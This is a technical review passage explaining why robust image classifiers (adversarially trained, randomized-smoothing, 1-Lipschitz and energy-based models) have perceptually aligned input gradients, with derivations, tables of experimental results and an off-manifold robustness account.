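Adversarial training can produce perceptually aligned gradients even when the attacks used in training are too weak for it to give much protection. Researchers have also found these gradients in networks that average their output over noise and in networks whose design limits how fast the output can change. All these methods discourage the output from changing sharply when the pixels change slightly. It is hard to say which works best, because most researchers judged the gradients by eye and used different networks, datasets and attack limits.

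### Randomized smoothing

Kaur and colleagues chose randomized smoothing because it can make a classifier robust without any adversarial training. Their ResNet-50 had learned from ImageNet photographs with added Gaussian noise. If p₁ and p₂ are the two highest averaged class probabilities, the radius of the L2 ball in which the smoothed prediction is guaranteed is

(σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.05, this radius is about 0.73.

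The smoothed network could add features of a target class to photographs. It could also turn Santurkar and colleagues' random seeds into images of a chosen class, though these often lacked overall coherence. For example, one image of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes.

At a noise level of σ = 1.0, the attack tended to produce a single object of the target class, while at σ = 0.25 it scattered features of the class across the image. A plausible reason is that strong noise hides small details, so the network has to rely on larger structures. Strong noise also makes the network more robust and less accurate. The number of noisy copies per step mattered less. Kaur and colleagues tried between 1 and 75 and saw little difference beyond 20.

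They also tried a network that other researchers had adversarially trained in its smoothed form. This training gives much higher certified accuracy (the share of images classified correctly with a proven robustness radius). The generated images looked about as good as before, so the extra robustness did not visibly improve alignment in this case.

### Why SmoothGrad maps are gradients of a smoothed model

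Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues had already proposed averaging gradients over noisy copies of an image in *SmoothGrad* (2017). They added imperceptible noise to a photograph and measured the gradient at one pixel along the line from the original to the noisy version. The network classified every image on the line correctly, but the gradient at that pixel fluctuated strongly. They concluded that a local average would be more meaningful than the gradient at a single point.

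This average equals the gradient of the smoothed model, and the proof is short. Let f be a class score and F its average over Gaussian noise η:

F(x) = E[ f(x + η) ], where η ~ N(0, σ²I)

The noise does not depend on x, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so

∇F(x) = E[ ∇f(x + η) ]

The left side is the input gradient of the smoothed score. SmoothGrad estimates the right side from a limited number of noisy copies of the input, so its output matches that gradient apart from sampling error.

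Smoothing removes rapid ripples from a function but barely changes its broad waves. In one dimension, averaging sin(ku) over Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ multiplies it by exp(−k²σ²/2). With σ = 0.01, the ripple 0.01·sin(1000u), whose slope reaches 10, shrinks by a factor of e⁵⁰, while the broad wave sin(u) loses only 0.005% of its height.

The identity holds only for the averaged quantity. It does not hold for the logarithm of an averaged probability, because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms. Taking absolute values before averaging also breaks the identity. The map explains the smoothed model, which may predict a different class from the original, especially if the original was not trained on noisy images.

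Smilkov and colleagues got the best maps with noise of 10–20% of the pixel range, and saw little change when they averaged over more than 50 noisy copies of the image. Training with noise also sharpened the maps, and combining it with SmoothGrad gave the clearest ones. But sharper maps do not guarantee that a model can generate images, since Fort and Whitaker did not get coherent pictures from CLIP using averaged gradients alone.

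### Small and large attack limits

Aggarwal, Sinha and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients*, asked how much robustness alignment requires. They trained the same type of network on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity limits from 1/255 to 8/255 and measured its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack:

| Training limit | Unmodified images | Attack with ε = 4/255 | Attack with ε = 8/255 |
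|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 91.0% | 34.3% | 4.5% |
| 2/255 | 90.9% | 50.8% | 14.4% |
| 4/255 | 89.8% | 61.3% | 27.3% |
| 8/255 | 87.3% | 74.0% | 47.4% |

The gradients aligned with the image at every training limit, including 1/255. Large untargeted attacks also changed the visible class, such as from cat to dog or frog to deer. A network can therefore have aligned gradients even when it has almost no robustness at the usual limit of 8/255 and loses no accuracy on unmodified images.

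This shows that a network can have aligned gradients without high robust accuracy, but not that it can have them without any robustness. The network trained at 1/255 still classified a third of the images correctly under an attack four times as large, while the standard network classified almost none correctly. Aggarwal and colleagues judged the gradients only by eye, so their pictures cannot show whether alignment was equally good at every limit.

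In their localisation experiment, the researchers used a network trained only on species labels to draw a box around the bird in a photograph. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was more than half of the area the two covered together. The researchers give the training limits as 0.5, 1 and 2, presumably out of 255.

| Training of the ResNet-50 | Correct box | Correct box and species | Correct species |
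|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.4% | 50.0% | 81.1% |
| Limit 0.5 | 77.9% | 61.0% | 78.7% |
| Limit 1 | 74.6% | 55.9% | 75.9% |
| Limit 2 | 69.9% | 50.1% | 70.0% |

The models given the weakest adversarial training located birds best, and came close to a specialised localisation method that got both the bounding box and the species right in 62.3% of cases. Models given stronger training may have located birds less well because they also recognised them less well.

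Training against weak attacks also helped networks trained on photographs of house numbers to read handwritten digits. Accuracy rose from 54.0% with standard training to 76.0% at an attack limit of 1/255, then fell to 69.3% at 8/255. Training with Gaussian noise instead of attacks gave most of the same benefit, reaching 74.7% at the lowest noise strength. Digit accuracy is only indirect evidence about gradients.

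Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with L2 adversarial training, randomized smoothing or a penalty on the size of the gradient, and varied the strength of each. They used LPIPS to compare the networks' input gradients with the score from a diffusion model. With all three methods, similarity rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate strength and then fell. The researchers therefore distinguish weak, "Bayes-aligned" and excessive robustness. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, very strong adversarial training lowered both similarity and accuracy.

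These results agree with Aggarwal and colleagues' finding that aligned gradients don't require maximum robustness, but they also suggest that very weak adversarial training produces less aligned gradients than moderate training. LPIPS is an imperfect measure of alignment because its developers designed it to compare photographs rather than gradients.

### L2 and L-infinity limits

Aligned gradients appear under both common norms. Kaur and colleagues and Srinivas and colleagues studied L2 robustness, while Aggarwal and colleagues trained against L-infinity attacks. These experiments cannot show which norm gives better gradients, because their limits differ in size as well as shape. An L-infinity perturbation of size ε in d pixel values can have an L2 length of up to ε√d. For CIFAR-10, with d = 3,072, an L-infinity limit of 8/255 allows an L2 length of up to 1.74, more than three times the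 usual L2 limit of 0.5. But the L2 limit lets an attacker change a single value by 0.5, about 16 times the L-infinity limit.

The clearest known difference, found by Lunk and colleagues, is that L-infinity training makes gradients sparser and L2 training does not. Sparser gradients may make saliency maps tidier, but they don't necessarily produce better images.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, tested the link between alignment and robustness separately for each norm. Their measure, structural gradient alignment, finds the edges in an image and in the model's input gradient, turns both into black-and-white maps and scores how well they match. They applied it to 38 classifiers and vision-language models in four groups, one with L2 robustness rankings and three with L-infinity rankings. Within each group, they checked whether the more robust model of each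 pair also scored higher.

With unlabelled public images and no information about the models' robustness, the two orders agreed on 83.7% of pairs on average, compared with 50% for random scores. Agreement fell substantially when Wang and colleagues shuffled the positions of the gradient values, so the arrangement of the values mattered as well as their size. They make no claims across norms. A match between edges shows that a gradient follows the picture, but not that it can add features of another class.

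### Networks with a bounded rate of change

A function f is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than the distance between two inputs:

|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ ‖x − z‖₂

If a 1-Lipschitz network predicts one of two classes from the sign of f(x), no perturbation shorter than |f(x)| can change the prediction. Randomized smoothing gives a similar bound, since Φ⁻¹ of a smoothed probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance. But smoothing gets its bound by averaging many outputs, whereas a 1-Lipschitz network gets it from the design of its layers.

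Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues (2022), in *On the explainable properties of 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks*, trained such networks with a loss from optimal transport, the problem of moving one distribution onto another over the shortest total distance:

average of f over class −1 − average of f over class +1 + λ · average of max(0, m − y·f(x))

The first two terms push the outputs for the two classes apart, and the third penalises images whose margin is below m. Serrurier and colleagues proved that, for the best possible f, the gradient at an image x points along the line between x and its partner in the other class under the transport plan. If the classes are far enough apart, the nearest point on the decision boundary is x − f(x)∇f(x), which lies on the same line, so the shortest adversarial perturbation moves x towards the other class.

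This explains why the gradient has structure, but not why following it should produce natural images. The images on a straight line between two photographs are blends of the two, and a trained network only approximates the best f. In practice, following the gradients changed images of digits and clothing convincingly, but the results on ImageNet were less clear. Serrurier and colleagues suggest that a transport plan for every pair of ImageNet's 1,000 classes may be too hard to learn.

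The saliency maps did better. On ImageNet, the researchers tested whether replacing the pixels that a map marks as important lowers the class score. When they replaced pixels with random noise, the correlation was 0.240 for the 1-Lipschitz ResNet-50 and 0.004 for an ordinary one. When they used a fixed value, the correlations were 0.147 and 0.049. They also compared the maps with ClickMe, a dataset in which people marked the parts of about 200,000 ImageNet images that matter for recognition. The 1-Lipschitz networks agreed with people better than any of more than 100 other networks, including a ResNet-50 trained specifically to match human markings. This is stronger evidence than the researchers' own visual judgement, but it concerns where the gradient is large, not what changing an image along the gradient would produce.

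Serrurier and colleagues also report that plain gradients of 1-Lipschitz networks are nearly identical to their SmoothGrad maps, so averaging is unnecessary. On Fashion-MNIST, the distance between the two kinds of map was about a ninth of that for an ordinary network, but on ImageNet it was only 14% smaller. Training the 1-Lipschitz networks took three to six times as long, and their ImageNet accuracy was 67%, or 70% with twice as many parameters, compared with 75% for the ordinary network.

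### Other architectures and tasks

The groups in the study by Wang and colleagues could include models with different architectures, so the link between robustness and alignment is probably not specific to one design. However, their average does not separate convolutional networks from vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn relations among them. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* found that, across 48 face recognition networks, more robust models had more recognisable gradients, most clearly after adversarial training.

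*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) compares architectures directly, but on judgements of image similarity rather than gradients. On one benchmark, a robust convolutional ConvNeXt-B outperformed two robust vision transformers of similar size, with and without an attack. On a second benchmark, it matched them on unmodified images and did slightly worse under attack. These results are too limited to show that either architecture has better-aligned gradients. Most of the gradient experiments above used networks trained on labelled images, so they provide little evidence about self-supervised robust training.

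Alignment also extends to segmentation networks, which assign a class to every pixel. In *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients*, Sandoval-Segura (2022) erased part of a photograph and used PGD to fill the gap so that the network's output matched the correct segmentation. A standard network filled it with fine, meaningless patterns. Two networks trained against L-infinity attacks with ε = 0.03 usually produced plausible colours and shapes, such as an aircraft's rudder or windows, but failed on a face. When he erased a car's headlights, one of the two restored a plausible right headlight but not the left one, and the other restored neither.

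A fourth network used a frozen feature extractor from an L2-robust ImageNet classifier, but its segmentation layers had standard training. It classified 68.4% of pixels correctly under attack, compared with 20.5% for the standard network and 80.4% for the better of the two adversarially trained ones. Its filled regions were still poor. Robust features in part of a network may therefore not be enough, although this network also differed from the others in its training data and attack norm.

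Even the adversarially trained segmentation networks made less realistic images than robust classifiers do. Sandoval-Segura could not finish training these networks, so the segmentation task may not be the cause.

The table brings together the evidence on each method.

| Method and study | Threat model or guarantee | Alignment found | How the researchers judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing, Kaur and colleagues | L2 guarantee, σ = 0.25 to 1.0 | Yes, with more coherent objects at high σ | Generated images, by eye |
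| SmoothGrad on standard networks, Smilkov and colleagues | None during training | Sharper maps | Saliency maps, by eye |
| Adversarial training, Aggarwal and colleagues | L-infinity, ε = 1/255 to 8/255 | Yes, at every limit | Gradients and large attacks, by eye |
| Adversarial training, smoothing and gradient penalty, Srinivas and colleagues | L2 attacks, Gaussian noise or no explicit attack | Yes, strongest at intermediate strength | LPIPS similarity to a diffusion model's score |
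| Various robust models, Wang and colleagues | L2 and L-infinity, in separate groups | Generally higher in more robust models | Match between edges in image and gradient |
| 1-Lipschitz networks, Serrurier and colleagues | L2 guarantee | Yes in saliency maps, less clearly in altered ImageNet images | Human markings, pixel replacement and inspection by eye |
| Adversarially trained segmentation, Sandoval-Segura | L-infinity, ε = 0.03 | Yes, but weaker than in classifiers | Filled-in and generated images, by eye |
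| Segmentation with only a robust feature extractor, Sandoval-Segura | L2, ε = 3, for the extractor | Little | Filled-in images, by eye |

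## Reading a classifier's gradient as the score of an energy model

Every classifier can be read as a rough model of how probable each image is. Following the gradient of a class then resembles a diffusion model following the score, which would explain why the gradient can look like part of an image. Ordinary training barely constrains this implicit model, but several researchers have argued that adversarial training does, because the search for adversarial examples resembles a step in training an explicit probability model.

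### The probability model inside a classifier

An energy-based model gives each image x a number E(x), its energy, and treats images with low energy as probable:

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z

The constant Z is the integral of exp(−E(x)) over all possible images, which nobody can compute for photographs. But Z does not depend on x, so it does not affect the score, ∇ log p(x) = −∇E(x).

Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, pointed out that an ordinary classifier already supplies such energies. With fᵧ(x) for the logit of class y, they define the joint density of an image and a class as

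p(x, y) = exp(fᵧ(x)) / Z

Summing over the classes gives the density of the image alone:

p(x) = Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)) / Z

The joint energy is E(x, y) = −fᵧ(x), and the image energy is E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)). Dividing the joint density by the image density cancels the normalizing constant Z and gives the usual softmax formula for p(y|x), so treating the classifier as an energy model doesn't change its predictions.

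The score for a class follows in one step. Because p(x|y) = p(x, y) / p(y),

log p(x|y) = fᵧ(x) − log Z − log p(y)

Only fᵧ(x) depends on the image, so ∇ log p(x|y) = ∇fᵧ(x). The input gradient of a logit is therefore the score of the model's distribution for that class. Classifier guidance instead uses the gradient of the log-probability, log p(y|x), which is this score minus the score of the model's image density p(x). Following that gradient increases an image's density under the class relative to its density under images in general. Either gradient would be meaningful if the model's distribution resembled that of real images.

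### What ordinary training leaves open

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed why this resemblance is not guaranteed. Adding the same function g(x) to every logit leaves the predictions and the loss unchanged, but changes the logit gradient to ∇fᵧ(x) + ∇g(x), which can be anything, depending on the choice of g.

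Suppose a two-class classifier gives an image logits of 2 and 0, and so a probability of 88% for the first class. Adding 10 to both logits leaves this probability unchanged but multiplies the sum of their exponentials by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If the shift affects this image and few others, the altered classifier, read as an energy model, makes the image about 22,000 times more probable relative to the rest. The training labels contain no information about which version is right.

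*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows this effect in a VGG19 network that was altered without changing its outputs. After the alteration, heatmaps computed from the network's logits consistently highlighted the upper left corner of the picture, while those computed from its probabilities did not change.

Gradients of the log-probability, and of the difference between two logits, do not depend on g. In the experiments on robust models, Santurkar and colleagues generated images with the gradient of the loss, which is therefore independent of g, whereas Kaur and colleagues maximised the raw logit, whose gradient does depend on g. Srinivas and Fleuret note that the loss gradient is close to zero when the classifier is very confident, so small irregularities can dominate it.

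### Changing the implicit density directly

If the loss does not determine the logit gradients, it is odd that they have any structure in standard networks. Srinivas and Fleuret suggested that the implicit density happens to resemble the real one, and tested this by making the resemblance better or worse. They used score matching, a method that Aapo Hyvärinen introduced in 2005, which minimises the average over training images of

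tr(∇² log p(x|y)) + ½‖∇ log p(x|y)‖²

Up to a constant, this formula equals half the mean squared distance between the model's score and the true score, but it does not contain the true score. The trace term measures curvature and is low when the log density falls away on all sides of an image. The other term is small when the log density has a small gradient at the image. Together they favour a density with peaks near real images.

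The researchers added this objective to the training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. For another network they reversed the curvature term, which should worsen the match, and for a third they only penalised the size of the gradient. They then generated images by gradient ascent on a logit from random inputs, and a separately trained classifier tried to identify the intended class:

| Training | Accuracy on test images | Generated images identified correctly |
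|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| With score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| With reversed curvature term | 74.9% | 16.4% |
| With gradient penalty only | 76.6% | 80.1% |

Judged by eye, the gradients followed the same pattern and were clearest in the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks. None of the generated images looked realistic.

Srinivas and Fleuret moved the model's density both toward and away from the real density, so their experiment is better evidence of a causal link than a comparison of existing models. But to their surprise, the plain gradient penalty beat score matching in the generation test. The penalty only makes the logits change more slowly, so smoothness could explain much of the improvement even if the model's density doesn't closely match the real one. They conjectured that adversarial training has effects similar to score matching, and left the question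 to later work.

### How an attack resembles sampling

The usual way to train an energy-based model is to raise the likelihood of the training images. Each update of the weights lowers the energy of real images and raises the energy of images drawn from the model itself, so that the model stops treating unrealistic images as probable. Researchers draw these samples approximately with Langevin dynamics, which repeats the step

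x ← x − (α/2)·∇E(x) + random noise

Grathwohl and colleagues trained a classifier this way and named it a joint energy-based model, or JEM. The loss combined ordinary cross-entropy with a term that raised log p(x). They took 20 Langevin steps per update, usually continuing from earlier samples in a store of 10,000, so a single chain could run across many updates. On CIFAR-10, the JEM classified 92.9% of test images correctly and generated images with an FID of 38.4. Training regularly diverged, and they had to restart it with other settings.

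The JEM also had readable gradients without adversarial training. Grathwohl and colleagues altered random noise until each network was more than 90% confident that the image showed a car. The resulting images had no structure for the standard network, some structure for an L2-robust network, and recognisable features of cars for the JEM.

Grathwohl and colleagues remarked that adversarial training looks much like this procedure, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Contrastive Energy-based Model for Understanding the Generative Ability*, worked out the comparison. Without the projection and the rescaling of the gradient, a step of untargeted PGD is

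x ← x + α·∇ log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)) − α·∇fᵧ(x)

and a Langevin step for the image density is

x ← x + α·∇ log Σₖ exp(fₖ(x)) + random noise

A PGD step and a Langevin sampling step both contain the gradient that makes the image more probable under the model. PGD replaces the random noise in the Langevin step with a push away from the correct class.

The weight updates are related too. Let x̂ be a sample from the model and ŷ a class drawn from the model's prediction for it. The likelihood update for a real image x with label y follows the weight gradient of fᵧ(x) − f_ŷ(x̂), which Wang and colleagues split by adding and subtracting fᵧ(x̂):

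[ fᵧ(x) − fᵧ(x̂) ] + [ fᵧ(x̂) − f_ŷ(x̂) ]

The weight gradient of the right-hand bracket, averaged over ŷ, equals the weight gradient of log p(y|x̂). This is exactly the adversarial training update when x̂ is an adversarial example, and the ordinary training update when x̂ is a real image and y is its label. On this account, a standard classifier fails to generate images because it is never trained on its own samples, so training never corrects them.

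### Where the comparison breaks down

Adversarial training keeps only the right-hand bracket, which does not remove the freedom that Srinivas and Fleuret described. The adversarial loss is still a cross-entropy loss, evaluated at other points, so adding g(x) to every logit leaves the loss, the attacks and the log-probability gradients unchanged. The left-hand bracket would constrain g because it compares a logit at two different images. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, replaces the left-hand bracket with a penalty on changes in the predicted probabilities. Wang and colleagues treat this penalty as making the logits at x and x̂ equal, but even when the probabilities are equal, the logits can differ by a shift common to all classes.

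The adversarial training objective therefore constrains how the class densities differ from one another, but not the image density. If robust networks still have a better image density, the cause must be how they learn, for example their architecture or weight decay.

The attack is also a poor substitute for sampling. A sampler must be able to start from noise and reach any probable image, but the attack used to train the robust CIFAR-10 classifier in Wang and colleagues' work took seven steps and stayed within an L2 distance of 0.5 of a training image. The derivation also draws x̂ independently of the real image, while an adversarial example starts from that image and keeps its label. Training on points this close to real images does not by itself explain why the gradient remains useful all the way from a random seed to a picture.

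Randomized smoothing adds random noise to training images, with no inner search for an attack. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, interpret this noise as a blind attack that sometimes raises an image's energy. They trained ordinary classifiers on noisy images and then generated pictures from them. Objects were hard to recognise at a noise level of 8/255, the shape of a ship was visible at 16/255, and some cars, birds and ships were clear at 24/255. This fits their prediction that undirected noise has to be stronger than an attack, but it also fits the simpler explanation that noise smooths the classifier. Gradient penalties and 1-Lipschitz networks improve gradients without any step that resembles sampling, which favours smoothness as the common cause.

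### Energies during an attack and during training

In terms of energies, the cross-entropy loss is

L(x, y) = E(x, y) − E(x)

An untargeted attack can therefore raise the joint energy, lower the image energy or do both. Zhu and colleagues tracked the joint energy over 50 epochs of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. Attacks raised it, and the weight updates then lowered it for the same adversarial examples. Training an energy model does the reverse, since the sampler lowers the energy of the samples and the weight updates raise it. They argue that both procedures flatten the energy around real images. In their plots, the joint energy around a photograph was steep for a standard network, and lower and smoother for a robust one.

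They did not find a similar trend in the image energy. Its change after each weight update fluctuated around zero, as one would expect if the loss constrains it little. This is evidence against a close analogy with energy-model training, where the updates mainly adjust the image energy.

Mirza, Briglia and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding More Light on Robust Classifiers under the lens of Energy-based Models*, compared many attacks on a standard network, extending earlier work by Beadini and Masi (2022). Untargeted PGD on the cross-entropy loss drastically lowered the image energy, so the model assigned the misclassified images a higher probability than real ones. A targeted attack based on the same loss did the reverse. The Carlini-Wagner attack, which works on the gap between logits, hardly changed the image energy. Low image energy therefore results from attacking the cross-entropy loss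 and is not a general property of adversarial examples.

Mirza and colleagues found that the image energies of natural and adversarial examples stayed close for most of adversarial training, then diverged in the last phase as the error on attacked test images began to rise. TRADES kept the difference almost constant and showed less of this overfitting. Among publicly available robust models, the more robust ones also had smaller differences. The researchers stress that adversarial training does not explicitly enforce this smoothness. These are correlations, so they do not show that a smoother image energy causes either robustness or readable gradients.

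### Using the energies to generate better images

Santurkar and colleagues generated images with a targeted attack that lowers E(x, y) − E(x). This makes an image more typical of its class but can also make it less probable as an image. Zhu and colleagues dropped the image energy and followed the logit gradient alone, which gave better images, judged by eye. Wang and colleagues measured the effect on the robust CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 that Santurkar and colleagues had released. Following the logit gradient with added noise raised the Inception Score from 9.26 to 9.77. When they also increased the image density, the score reached 9.80.

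The FID improved much less, from 56.7 with the targeted attack to 56.3 and then 55.9. Santurkar and colleagues had reported an Inception Score of only 7.5 with a targeted attack, so other differences in procedure mattered more than the energy term. An early diffusion model in the same comparison had an FID of 3.17.

Wang and colleagues also generated images from a robust ResNet-50 trained without labels. Its adversarial training used a contrastive loss, which pushes a network to give two altered copies of the same image similar features. The generated images had an FID of 40.3, better than the supervised network's, so the generative ability does not depend on class labels.

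In a later study, *Understanding Adversarial Training with Energy-based Models* (2025), Mirza and colleagues report that robust classifiers used as generators have to trade image quality against variety. They improved both by choosing better starting images for each class and using the energy to decide when to stop.

### Joint energy and adversarial models

If adversarial training leaves the image density free, an obvious remedy is to add a loss that depends on it. Zhu and colleagues did this in joint energy adversarial training (JEAT), which attacks the joint energy directly and also trains the image density with Langevin samples. On CIFAR-10, they compared JEAT with a JEM under a 20-step PGD attack with an L-infinity limit of 8/255:

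| Model | Unmodified images | Under attack | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEM | 92.9% | 6.1% | 38.4 |
| JEAT | 85.2% | 30.6% | 38.2 |

The adversarial part increased robustness but reduced ordinary accuracy, and it hardly changed the FID. JEAT was still less robust than the network of Mądry and colleagues, which classified 45.8% of images correctly under a similar attack in 2017.

Zhu and colleagues also report that JEAT's score matches the true score best, because its score-matching objective was 0.023, compared with 0.33 for the JEM, 2.83 for an ordinary robust network and 6.97 for a standard one. But this objective would be exactly zero for a completely flat energy and negative for a perfect match. The lower values therefore show that the energy became flatter, not that its gradient got closer to the true score.

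Langevin sampling long limited such hybrids to small images. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) describes JEMs for ImageNet that work on the compressed codes of a pretrained autoencoder to make training computationally manageable, so their gradients apply to the codes rather than to pixels. *Scaling Transformer Energy-based Models For High Quality Image Synthesis* (2026) reports that an explicit energy model trained on contrasting samples can now scale to ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. Other attempts to give a generator an explicit energy have hurt image quality. The same paper reports FIDs of 73.4 and 75.5 for two such versions of Equilibrium Matching (lower is better).

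*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) also combines the two kinds of training, and treats adversarial examples as improbable images whose energy should be high. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Energy-Based Models via Adversarial Training*, replaced Langevin sampling altogether. Their method has two parts:

1. Train the classifier on ordinary adversarial examples.
2. Start from unrelated images, lower their image energy by gradient descent, and train the network to tell the results from real images by their energy.

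Unlike an ordinary attack, the search in the second part does not have to stay within a small distance of a training image. The loss in this part depends on E(x) itself, so adding g(x) to the logits would change the loss. Yin and colleagues report that training was stable on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, and that their largest model matched the image quality of VAR-d16, a generator that builds pictures step by step, and surpassed that of two diffusion models, ADM-G and LDM-4-G.

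This success does not confirm that the gradient is a score. Yin and colleagues prove that, at the optimum of their objective, the image energy is constant wherever real images occur, and each logit equals the log-probability of its class. The model therefore learns which images are possible, but not how probable each one is. *Learning Energy-Based Models With Adversarial Training*, by Yin, Li and Rohde, had reported the same for an earlier version without classes. Among real images, the gradient of a logit at the optimum thus contains only what separates the classes. Elsewhere, the energy only has to decrease towards real images for gradient descent to produce a recognisable picture.

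## Robustness away from the data manifold as an explanation

If natural images lie near a low-dimensional data manifold, a few directions of change turn a photograph into another plausible image, while many more only add unnatural patterns. Srinivas and colleagues use this difference to explain perceptually aligned gradients. They argue that a robust model reacts less to changes that leave the manifold than to changes along it, a property they call off-manifold robustness. Its input gradient then has to point along the manifold. Unlike the energy-based reading, this explanation does not require the classifier to contain a good estimate of how probable each image is.

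### Two ratios that coincide

At an image x on the manifold, the directions that stay on the manifold for a very small step form the tangent space. Any pattern of noise u splits into a part inside the tangent space and a perpendicular part, u_off. With f for the model's output for one class, a model is ρ₁-off-manifold robust if

E[ (f(x + u_off) − f(x))² ] / E[ (f(x + u) − f(x))² ] ≤ ρ₁

The numerator is the average squared change in the output when only the off-manifold part of the noise reaches the model, and the denominator is the change under the full noise. The second definition concerns the gradient. A model has ρ₂-on-manifold aligned gradients if

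‖∇f(x) − ∇ₒₙf(x)‖² / ‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ ρ₂

where ∇ₒₙf is the projection of the gradient onto the tangent space. This ratio is the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. It is 0 for a gradient inside the tangent space and 1 for a perpendicular one.

Srinivas and colleagues prove that the two ratios are equal for Gaussian noise in the limit of small σ. For a small step u, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately ∇f·u, and the average square of this product is σ²‖∇f‖². For the off-manifold part of the noise alone, the average is σ² times the squared length of the off-manifold part of the gradient. Dividing this average by the one for the full noise cancels σ² and leaves the second ratio.

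In a linear model f = a·x₁ + b·x₂ whose data all lie on the x₁ axis, off-manifold noise changes only x₂, so both ratios equal b²/(a² + b²). With a = 1, they are 0.9 when b = 3, because the gradient points mostly off the axis, and about 0.01 when b = 0.1. The two models make identical predictions on the data, where x₂ is always zero, but the distance from the point (1, 0) to the decision boundary f = 0 is 0.32 for the first model and almost 1 for the second. The first model has the kind of tilted boundary that Kim and colleagues suspected in standard networks.

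When the noise is larger, the result also depends on the manifold's curvature, because a long perpendicular step from a strongly curved surface can land on another part of it. Srinivas and colleagues expect image manifolds to be smooth enough for the property to hold beyond tiny perturbations.

The theorem holds for any differentiable function with a non-zero gradient, whether or not it was trained to be robust, so it shows only that two measurements agree. An explanation of aligned gradients must also say why gradients along the manifold look meaningful and why robust training produces them.

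### The gradients of an optimal classifier

For the first reason, Srinivas and colleagues turn to the Bayes-optimal classifier, the best classifier anyone could build with perfect knowledge of how images in each class arise. For equally common classes it is

p(y = i | x) = p(x | i) / Σⱼ p(x | j)

Off the manifold, every density in this formula is zero or undefined, so the formula can't be used there. The analysis therefore uses a slightly noisy version of the data, like the one diffusion models learn, so that every point has a positive density.

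They then divide each image into a signal, which carries information about the class, and a distractor, which does not. In a photograph of a bird, the bird is the signal and the background is the distractor, if backgrounds are unrelated to species. Formally, a mask m(x) marks the pixels to keep, and the remaining pixels, x ⊙ (1 − m), must have the same distribution for every class. Of the masks that meet this condition, the one that keeps the fewest pixels on average defines the signal. The signal manifold is the surface on which these signal parts lie.

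Their second theorem states that the input gradients of the Bayes-optimal classifier lie on the signal manifold. The proof starts from the gradient of the log-probability:

∇ log p(i | x) = ∇ log p(x | i) − Σⱼ p(j | x) ∇ log p(x | j)

Every gradient on the right is the score of one class. The proof assumes these scores are tangent to the data manifold, so their combination is tangent too. On the distractor pixels, every class has the same score d(x). The probabilities p(j | x) sum to 1, so the right-hand side becomes d(x) − d(x) = 0, and the gradient vanishes in the background. This would account for the maps that Srinivas and colleagues sought to explain, in which a robust model's gradient highlights the object and leaves out the rest. They hypothesise that gradients are perceptually aligned exactly when they lie on the signal manifold.

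The proof needs a stronger condition than the definition provides. Suppose an image has two pixels, each nearly black or nearly white at random, and the class depends on whether they match. Neither pixel alone gives any information about the class, so the definition allows one of them to be the distractor. But the optimal classifier needs both. The distractor's score is the same for every class only if the distractor adds no information about the class once the signal is known.

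Some datasets have no useful split between signal and distractor. In ordinary MNIST, the whole digit is signal and the background is always black. In a large collection of varied classes, almost any background gives information about the class, and Srinivas and colleagues give the example of a dataset that mixes natural scenes with pictures of deep space. Without a distractor, even the optimal classifier's gradient has no irrelevant region to leave out, and they caution against expecting it to be interpretable as a map of the important pixels. A definition based on general directions in pixel space, instead of individual pixels, might cover more cases, but they leave this to future work.

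### Why training removes off-manifold sensitivity first

The usual methods of robust training treat all directions alike. A gradient penalty, for example, adds λ‖∇f‖² to the loss, with no information about where the manifold is. But the on-manifold and off-manifold parts of the gradient are perpendicular, so the penalty splits into

λ‖∇ₒₙf‖² + λ‖∇ₒff‖²

The training images lie on the manifold, so a model can tell them apart only if its output changes along the manifold. Reducing the on-manifold penalty therefore conflicts with reducing the classification loss, but training can reduce the off-manifold penalty without fitting the labels any worse.

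The model with two inputs shows the order of events. Let the training points be (1, 0) with label 1 and (−1, 0) with label −1, and let gradient descent minimise the average of (f − y)² + λ(a² + b²). The best values are a = 1/(1 + λ) and b = 0 for any positive λ, but b only shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2ηλ at each step of size η. Starting from b = 3, with η = 0.01, a run of 1,000 steps gives:

| Penalty λ | a | b | Off-manifold share, b²/(a² + b²) |
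|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.46 | 0.86 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Without a penalty, b keeps its initial value because x₂ is zero at every training point. A moderate penalty removes almost all of b and leaves most of a. Only a strong penalty also destroys the sensitivity that the model needs to predict the labels.

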